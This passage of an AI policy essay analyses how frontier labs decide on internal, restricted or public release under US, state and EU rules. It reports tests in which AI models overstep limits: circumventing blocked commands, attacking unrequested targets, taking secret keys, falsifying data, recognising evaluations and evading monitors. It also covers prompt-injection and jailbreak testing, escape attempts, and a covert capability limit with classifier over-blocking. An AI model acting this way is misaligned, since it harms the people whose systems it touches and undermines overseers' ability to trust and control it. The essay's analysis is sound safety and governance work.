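The document was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on 13 October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). An account of the task force's meeting with the labs on 3 December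 covers a different agreement and does not mention publishing the framework.

### Whether the review works as a licence

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime. But ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licence, the Commerce Department took two models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had given that model the "green light". In Conner's view, the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access to models and decides when the public can use them, without any law from Congress authorizing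 this.

Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to the government using this power in secret and without review. His example is an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, while requiring disclosure and guaranteeing access to the courts. He mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

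People who rarely agree with Conner have reached the same conclusion. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted this when Trump signed the order and described the prediction as confirmed by 26 June. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result would be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The worry is older than the order. Trump cancelled a first signing ceremony in May after calls from David Sacks, who later defended the June order, and others in the industry. According to Lawfare, one fear about that draft was that a voluntary review would become a licence.

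The White House rejects the charge, saying on 7 July that it "did not approve or disapprove" OpenAI's decision to release a model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). By this account, officials test and advise, while the labs decide whether to release their models. The text of the order supports that, and Newsday reported that the three leading labs welcomed the order when Trump signed it.

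The White House is legally right that the review is voluntary, because a lab that ignores it breaks no rule. But section 3 of the executive order only prevents that section from being used to create a licence. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including BIS's power to issue letters, so a lab can still face restrictions outside the review. Commerce could therefore issue the June order without contradicting the executive order's text, even though Conner calls the two a "stark contradiction".

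Cato argues that companies that refuse the tests will likely face retaliation, but no lab is known to have refused. Anthropic says it took part in pre-release testing of Fable 5, and it still lost the model three days after launch, so its case shows little about what happens to labs that refuse. It does suggest that cooperating before launch does not protect a lab afterwards. That makes the review less like a licence than Conner supposes, since a licence usually gives its holder some security. Labs still face pressure to cooperate. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling".

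None of these critics claims that a lab needs permission to use a model internally. If the review is a licence, it applies only to release, which gives internal use a regulatory advantage unrelated to safety.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the federal agreements discussed here, only this one clearly covers models before release. According to the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the signatories agreed to maintain internal controls during both training and deployment, to track how models behave in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that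 the controls work, and an independent board committee reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Because of the wording about training, a model like Model 2 would fall under the controls even if nobody outside the lab ever used it, and an outside auditor would have a reason to look at how the lab supervises it. But the accord does not limit what a lab may do with the model or require it to publish anything about it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the signing as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

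The original page had no dates. The companies and the task force set some on 3 December, according to CNA (2026), citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, wording that leaves room for the meeting to happen later.

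Nobody can enforce the accord directly. Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that publicly announces its controls and then ignores them might still face action under older law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already investigating several AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, whose job includes considering how existing liability law applies to AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump created the task force on 4 October and its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, so around the beginning of February.

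### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates internal use more than any federal rule does. It applies most heavily to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and describe how the company reviews its precautions when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". So a Californian lab that gives thousands of staff a new model without a review may be breaking a published commitment that state law requires it to keep.

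The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it has proposed. These summaries are confidential, so state officials may learn something about the risks of an unannounced model while customers and competitors know nothing. The law does not require the company to name the model in public or to stop using it.

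The company must also publish a transparency report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. The act defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model itself. Giving an outside firm access for testing therefore does not require a report, but giving a bank access so it can find flaws in its own software does. A lab should treat restricted access as a release in California, even if it has only a few dozen partners.

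The act's rules on accidents are narrower. A company must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but most categories of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that hurt nobody would often fall outside these categories. That fits Axios' report that the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

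New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, including on internal use, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. A lab that plans to keep using a model internally past that date should prepare for the New York rules now. Illinois' SB 315 also mentions internal use, but its definitions and starting date may differ from California's, so a lab should check them separately.

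### The EU AI Act

Unlike California, the European Union largely exempts internal use. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and those duties generally start when a company places a model on the EU market. The act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the act, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

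The first condition could be awkward for a frontier lab. Anthropic's in-house work with Model 2 can feed into models it sells, and a regulator could argue that the work is essential to those products. The lab could reply that generating training data is ordinary development, and that the customer gets a different model, which must meet the duties itself. This reply seems stronger, since nearly all development work eventually feeds a product and the exemption would otherwise mean little. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the binding articles, and the question is open.

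The second condition might matter if an internal model screened job applicants or read customers' private conversations. The same question would arise if a model broke into an outside organisation's systems, as several did during security tests in 2026, though the drafters probably did not have such a case in mind.

Restricted access ends the exemption as soon as one partner in the EU can use the model commercially, even free of charge. The act then requires technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments, security measures and reports of serious incidents to regulators. A lab can delay these duties by choosing only partners outside the EU. It may still have to contact the European Commission before release, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines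 treat that duty as arising before training ends. The regulator may therefore already know about an unannounced model if the lab intends to sell it in Europe.

### The rules against the three options

| Rule | Internal use | Restricted access | Public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control by letter to one company (binding) | Could cover foreign staff and offices abroad | Could cover foreign partners and partners' foreign employees; Commerce may approve a list | Could cover every foreign user, if online access counts as an export, which lawyers dispute |
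| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | No review period, though the lab may ask whether the model is covered | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model | The same period before the partner stage; unclear if the lab skips that stage |
| Commerce testing agreements (voluntary) | Not aimed at models without a planned release | Tests may happen at this stage | Access before and after release |
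| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes, through controls during training | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (binding) | Published framework must cover it; regular confidential summaries to the state | Counts as deployment, so a transparency report is due, unless partners mainly evaluate the model | Transparency report due by launch |
| New York's RAISE Act (binding from 1 January 2027) | Yes, much as in California | Yes, with 72 hours to report incidents | Yes, with 72 hours to report incidents |
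| Illinois' SB 315 | Mentions it; check the duties and starting date | Check how the act defines release | Check how the act defines release |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Largely exempt, if the use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights | Applies once a partner in the EU has commercial access | Applies if the launch includes the EU |

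## What to test before choosing

Before picking an option, a lab needs to know how much harm the new model could help someone do, whether the safeguards would stop that person, whether the model stays within what users have told it to do, and whether anyone could steal its files. Weak safeguards mostly rule out a public launch, and weak security around the files rules out even internal use.

### Dangerous ability

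Labs test for dangerous capabilities with automated benchmarks, which they can repeat on every version of a model, and with slower assessments by human experts. Testers try to elicit the model's best performance, because a model that refuses or underperforms in a test may do better for a determined criminal. The lab then compares the results with the capability thresholds in its safety framework.

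OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical | What OpenAI needs at High |
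|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to make a known weapon | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
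| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Strong security |

At the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It had not yet worked out that standard when it published the framework in April 2025, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

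OpenAI first had to apply the rule to Astra, which it rated Critical on 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

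OpenAI halted only part of its training. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. A strict reader of the framework could call continuing to train a breach. OpenAI could reply that the same document elsewhere asks only for safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The rating delayed Astra by a few weeks but did not permanently rule out any option, since the release began on 3 September.

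OpenAI has said that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building and will be rewritten. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the text dates from December 2023. OpenAI still applied the thresholds from the April 2025 version to Astra.

Crossing one of Anthropic's capability thresholds now obliges the company to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not by itself rule out any release option. Fable 5.1 crossed the lower of the two biological thresholds and still went on sale, with classifiers. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections, called AI Safety Levels, for each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could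 not put them in place in time. Since February 2026 the policy has instead centred on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, bases its rules on Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Before a broad release, an internal governance body must approve a written argument that the model is safe, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced ability in AI research. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier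 Safety Framework v3.1*, supports the new levels but describes the governance section as thin and criticises Google's reliance on its own judgement.

A lab may also publish a threshold without promising to stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve companies' policies and found conditions for halting development in only eight.

OpenAI's rules are the clearest about which options a bad test result rules out. A High rating in cybersecurity rules out a public launch and partner access until the safeguards against misuse are good enough, and large-scale internal use until the lab can contain the model's own mistakes. A Critical rating rules out every option for a time. A High rating in self-improvement rules out nothing as long as security is strong, which is surprisingly light for the models that labs most want to keep for their own research. OpenAI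 also plans for a report on safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend) when a model reaches High in any area. This report may cover some of the gap.

### Strength of the safeguards

If a model has dangerous abilities, the next step is to test how hard its safeguards are to get past. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, adds classifiers, and investigates suspicious accounts afterwards. Testers can attack each layer alone to measure its strength, or all of them together to measure how hard the whole system is to get past.

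OpenAI's published figures are mostly for the model alone. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an automated attacker it had kept out of training, to check that the model could also resist attacks it hadn't trained on.

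Attackers can try again, so the refusal rate on one attempt matters less than the chance of resisting many. If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the model resists all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, it would resist all of ten attempts only about 41% of the time. This is not a forecast for Astra, because real attempts are not independent and classifiers would stop some of those that get past the model. OpenAI measures the effect of repeated attempts directly by letting automated attackers adjust their strategy over several turns, and it counts a success only if the model resists every attempt in a given budget. Astra also improved on earlier models in this test.

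Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested a related weakness by hiding malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. With safeguards on, the attacks worked within 15 attempts per scenario an estimated 8.5% of the time on Astra and 27.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks target a legitimate user's agent, so vetting customers does little to prevent them.

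#### What hours of testing can prove

Labs often report how many hours outsiders have spent looking for jailbreaks. If testers find none in *T* hours, and we generously assume that successes would arrive at a steady rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per hour, at 95% confidence. For example, finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible with one success every 1,000 hours. If 10,000 members of the public each spent an hour trying, the lab should be prepared for about ten successes.

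The calculation also assumes that the public is as skilled as the testers and has the same access. Most users are less skilled, but a few may be more skilled, and they can share what they find. Hours are harder to compare when attacks are automated, because a program can make many more attempts in an hour than a person can.

The results of testing matter more than its length. A lab can often train a classifier against a narrow jailbreak, as Anthropic did after the June dispute over Fable 5, but blocking a single behaviour will not stop a universal jailbreak. A lab that knows of an unfixed universal jailbreak should not launch publicly, because anyone who learns the method could then use the model's full abilities. It can still use the model internally and can probably give access to partners whose identities it knows and whose use it logs.

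A shared severity scale would help with the cases in between. Anthropic and its partners began drafting one in the summer, and OpenAI said in September that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and they may settle on a scale there. Until then, each company grades its own jailbreaks, so a rating such as "critical severity" depends on who applies it.

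### Staying within what users allow

A model can also cause harm when nobody has asked it to. The AI agents that labs now sell can run programs, use accounts and work for hours, and they sometimes take steps outside the task in order to finish it. To test for this, labs give a model tasks it can complete most quickly by ignoring a restriction, and count how often it does so.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. After an automatic reviewer blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. After an ordinary warning or access error, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In very difficult hacking exercises, OpenAI also planted tempting targets outside the assigned task, which Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

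OpenAI then replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. Astra's rate was only 0.063%, but a company's agents may carry out many tasks. Astra was also more likely than Sol to look for passwords and keys.

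#### The British results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result when it ran Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which nothing the model did could reach a real system. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra acted against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly.

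On 28 September AISI published higher figures, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of Astra completed attacks nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers were off, so these figures describe the model rather than the product customers use. The difference between 12% and 29.2% probably comes from different test conditions or counting methods.

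So the models rank in opposite orders on the two sets of tests. Ability may explain part of this. AISI counted completed attacks, and a stronger model is more likely to complete one that it starts, so Astra could score worse even if it were no more inclined to overstep. OpenAI's training against cheating may also carry over better to the kinds of barrier in its own tests than to those in AISI's. OpenAI cautions that its clean result in the hacking exercises covers only two planted targets. I would not put much weight on either ranking as a general measure of which model is safer. The drop to 2 in 500 is more useful because it suggests that explicit limits prevent most overstepping, though people often leave limits unstated.

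#### When the model recognises the test

Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the AISI exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects to be graded, which would make the results understate the risk. It may also behave badly because it thinks nothing around it is real, and the results would then overstate the risk.

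AISI did not know how much this had influenced Astra and was running further experiments. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets are fake, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI also pointed to earlier security incidents in which other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped. A model that behaves dangerously whenever it believes it is in a simulation could still cause real harm if that belief is wrong.

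Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found the same problem. Astra's written reasoning showed that it recognised the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates like these were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

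Counting these moments depends on reading the model's reasoning, which has become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there, is less likely to include incriminating information, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to. The percentages above therefore count only the recognition that Astra wrote down.

Real incidents avoid the problem of simulation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Without a rate, this number can't show which model is worse, but it shows that the behaviour happens outside the test environment.

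#### Which options this closes

A model that oversteps its instructions is a problem even when only staff use it, because they give agents real accounts and real code. Restricting access to trusted partners helps much less here than it does against misuse, because a partner's trustworthiness does not stop an agent from misbehaving. A lab whose model tests poorly can keep studying it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, but should not let it work freely for staff, partners or the public. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did worse than its predecessor on deception and on staying within its authority.

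OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra has to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. It also monitors everything the model does with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Constantin reported that it was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do. Developers therefore need to measure a model's abilities correctly to decide how closely to monitor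 it.

### Theft of the model's files

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its classifiers and outside the lab's control. This is much like an open-weight release, except that the thief decides who can use the model.

A lab tests its protection by having people try to break in, for example from an ordinary employee's account, and seeing whether they reach the files. Labs mostly describe their precautions and publish little about the test results, presumably because a list of weaknesses would help a thief. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, and has tightened access to them. The outside analysis of Google DeepMind's framework lists a raised security standard, which Google calls Security Level 2+, among the main improvements in the April version.

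The closest thing to a published test result concerns models escaping rather than theft by outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes setting teams of the company's strongest models to escape from its research systems and reach the internet. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Singh's report gives no details of these vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot tell whether a thief could have used them. But a vulnerability that lets a program escape may also help a person to get data out.

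Weak security rules out every option, because the model's files need protection whether or not the lab has customers. In OpenAI's framework, strong security is the only requirement shared by all three areas at the High rating, and it applies while the model is still in development. A public launch can increase the risk if running the model on several cloud companies' computers creates more copies to protect.

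According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. A thief who cannot steal one lab's model can try a competitor with a similar one. This is a good reason for labs to agree on common standards, but a poor excuse for any lab to fall below them.

### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A safety case is one way to combine these results into a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures kill people have used safety cases for years. The lab uses the test results as evidence and has to write down why they support its conclusion, which makes gaps easier to see.

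On 28 September OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents early guidelines, although this condition is often called a requirement, and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It says labs will struggle to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

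The fullest account of the procedure comes from the Chinese financial press. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority safety alert in time. The dissenting report seems to me the most valuable part because it makes disagreeing someone's job, though the dissenter and the reviewers all work for OpenAI.

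By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before outside use. Its Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" look at those decisions, so it is unclear how often they do.

Outside evaluators are the main check on a lab's own judgement. OpenAI's own hacking exercises on Astra had found no problems, but AISI's exercises then found the model attacking outside targets. Apollo, another outside evaluator, had only three days with a near-final version and could see the model's reasoning for only two of them. Evaluators depend on the lab for access, so a lab that wants useful evidence should bring them in early enough to act on a bad result.

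### From findings to options

The first three rows of this table come from OpenAI's rules, except for the suggestions about partners. The other rows follow from the reasoning above, and a lab with a different tolerance for risk could set some of the limits differently.

| Finding | Internal use | Restricted access | Public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology | Open with strong security | Open with safeguards against misuse; vetted scientists may need looser ones | Closed until safeguards against misuse hold up |
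| High in cybersecurity | Small-scale use open; large-scale use needs protection against the model's own misbehaviour | Open with safeguards against misuse, mainly for defenders | Closed until safeguards against misuse hold up |
| Critical in any area | Closed until Critical-level safeguards exist | Closed until then | Closed until then |
| Narrow jailbreak that adds little to existing tools | Open | Open | Open, with a fix under way |
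| Universal jailbreak | Open | Open to known users with logging | Closed |
| Model often oversteps its instructions | Sandbox only | Closed | Closed |
| Model rarely oversteps but often recognises tests | Open in stages, with monitoring | Open after a period of internal use | Open after wider evidence, with monitoring |
| Intruder could reach the files | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Suppose a lab has trained a successor model called Heron. Experts rate its cybersecurity capability High but not Critical, because it still needs human help against well-protected systems. Outside testers spend 2,000 hours on its safeguards and find one narrow jailbreak, which yields nothing that older models could not produce. In 500 simulated runs without explicit limits, Heron oversteps in 15 (3%). In 40% of the runs, it mentions in its reasoning that this might be a test. A security firm starts from an ordinary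 employee's account and reaches the storage that holds Heron's files.

Because of the break-in, the lab should stop all use of Heron for now, repair the storage and hire the firm to try breaking in again. Testing the storage first would have saved time, since the files needed protection from the first checkpoint.

Once the repair holds, the lab can consider internal use. If its staff ran 10,000 agent tasks a day and one in a hundred resembled the simulated exercises, a 3% rate would mean about three violations a day. That is too many for agents with real accounts, so the lab keeps Heron in a sandbox while retraining it. The new version commits no violations in 500 runs. By the same calculation as for jailbreaks, its true rate could still be 0.6%, or about one violation every two days. The rate could be higher if Heron behaved well because it recognised the test. The lab might accept that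 risk for a few hundred closely monitored staff, and later for partners who use Heron only to check their own code.

A public launch with a million tasks a day is harder to justify, even though the jailbreak results look good enough for a release. On the same assumptions, the 0.6% upper bound would allow up to 60 violations a day. If the model committed no violations in 5,000 runs, that limit would fall to about six. The lab would then have to judge whether its monitors could catch those six, and how much of the clean record was due to the model detecting that it was being tested.

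## Public launch with safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public at less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, a model of the same class it had held back from general release two months earlier. Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had changed the system around the model by adding new classifiers, a fallback, a rule on keeping customers' data and, for about two days, a limit it applied without telling users.

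### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

Classifiers screened each request to Fable 5 for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Fable 5 answered all other requests with effectively the same performance as the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the average share of sessions with any fallback at under 5%.

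Anthropic preferred to send requests in forbidden areas to Opus 4.8 rather than refuse them, because the older model's answer is still useful to someone with an innocent question. This let the company define those areas broadly. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* that Diane Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, called the fallback the most viable approach the company had considered and accepted that some harmless requests would go to the older model.

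#### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity classifiers covered scouting a network and moving through it as well as writing attack code. With them on, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive tasks in Anthropic's tests, but those tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One of Anthropic's partners tried 30 published jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

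By the rule of thumb used earlier for jailbreak testing, a clean record over 1,000 hours is compatible with about one success every 333 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. That a skilled team got so far so quickly worries me more than the clean bounty result reassures me. Anthropic aimed only to make universal jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch an attacker before any large-scale use.

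The classifiers soon blocked requests from ordinary users. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, which summarises reporting by The Register, lists complaints that users filed with Anthropic. One user could not get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect, and another reported blocks on harmless messages.

#### Biology and chemistry

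Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it was no longer sure that this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. One reason for its doubt was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Without training for the task, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

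This was the least precise of the safeguards, and it prevented the public from using the model for one of its best purposes. Anthropic acknowledged this drawback and said it had prioritized a fast release over precise filters.

#### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread across fifty requests. Anthropic therefore required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time staff looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

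Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business readers that the data retention rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explained that this could be controversial because regulated industries need to opt out of data retention, as customers could with earlier models. Some evaluators also refused to send Fable 5 their private test questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, so a measure meant to improve safety made the model harder to check.

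#### The hidden limit on rival AI

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building competing frontier models. When the system detected such work, it made the model less useful, with no fallback and no notice to the user. Anthropic described the practice in the system card, but users could not tell whether a poor answer was deliberate.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude had become very good at speeding up AI research, and that AI might improve faster than society could adapt. This account comes from celebsover50's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, an unofficial copy of a Wired article. It also quotes a critic named Brown, who said Anthropic seemed to be starting to "pull the ladder up behind them". He pointed out that developers would not know when they had broken the rules, and that outside firms testing Fable 5 might unknowingly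 measure a degraded model.

Willison, a programmer, made a different objection on his weblog. He argued that if the aim is to slow AI development, the lab with the strongest model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic had done the reverse, which lets the frontier advance and widens the leader's advantage. This is a good argument against the limit as a way to slow AI down. It is weaker if the aim is to keep dangerous research abilities from people Anthropic cannot supervise, though a visible block would have served that aim as well.

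Anthropic reversed course within a day or so. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the reversal on 10 June, after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post that objected to the secrecy more than to the limit, includes a note dated 11 June that the safeguard had become visible.

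### The arithmetic of over-blocking

Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
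|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 flagged requests, 99 are harmful, or about 1 in 100. The numbers are invented, but most flags will be wrong whenever harmful requests are much rarer than the classifier's false alarms. For half of all flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests.

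Anthropic's figure of under 5% counts sessions rather than requests, so the same arithmetic helps interpret it. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of requests at random, a harmless session of five requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag, and a session of 100 requests has a 63% chance. The average can therefore be low even if people who use the model for long tasks, which is what Anthropic advertises Fable for, are interrupted often. False alarms also cluster by profession, so a security engineer may trigger the filter far more often than a novelist.

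Storing requests for a while makes it possible to judge whole accounts, which separates harmless users from attackers far better than judging single requests. A harmless user who sends 100 requests would expect one false flag, and the chance of ten or more is below one in ten million if flags are independent. An attacker who sends 100 harmful requests would collect about 99 flags. This is a decent argument for the 30-day rule. The security engineer is again the hard case to classify, because their flags are not independent and their account may look like an attacker's.

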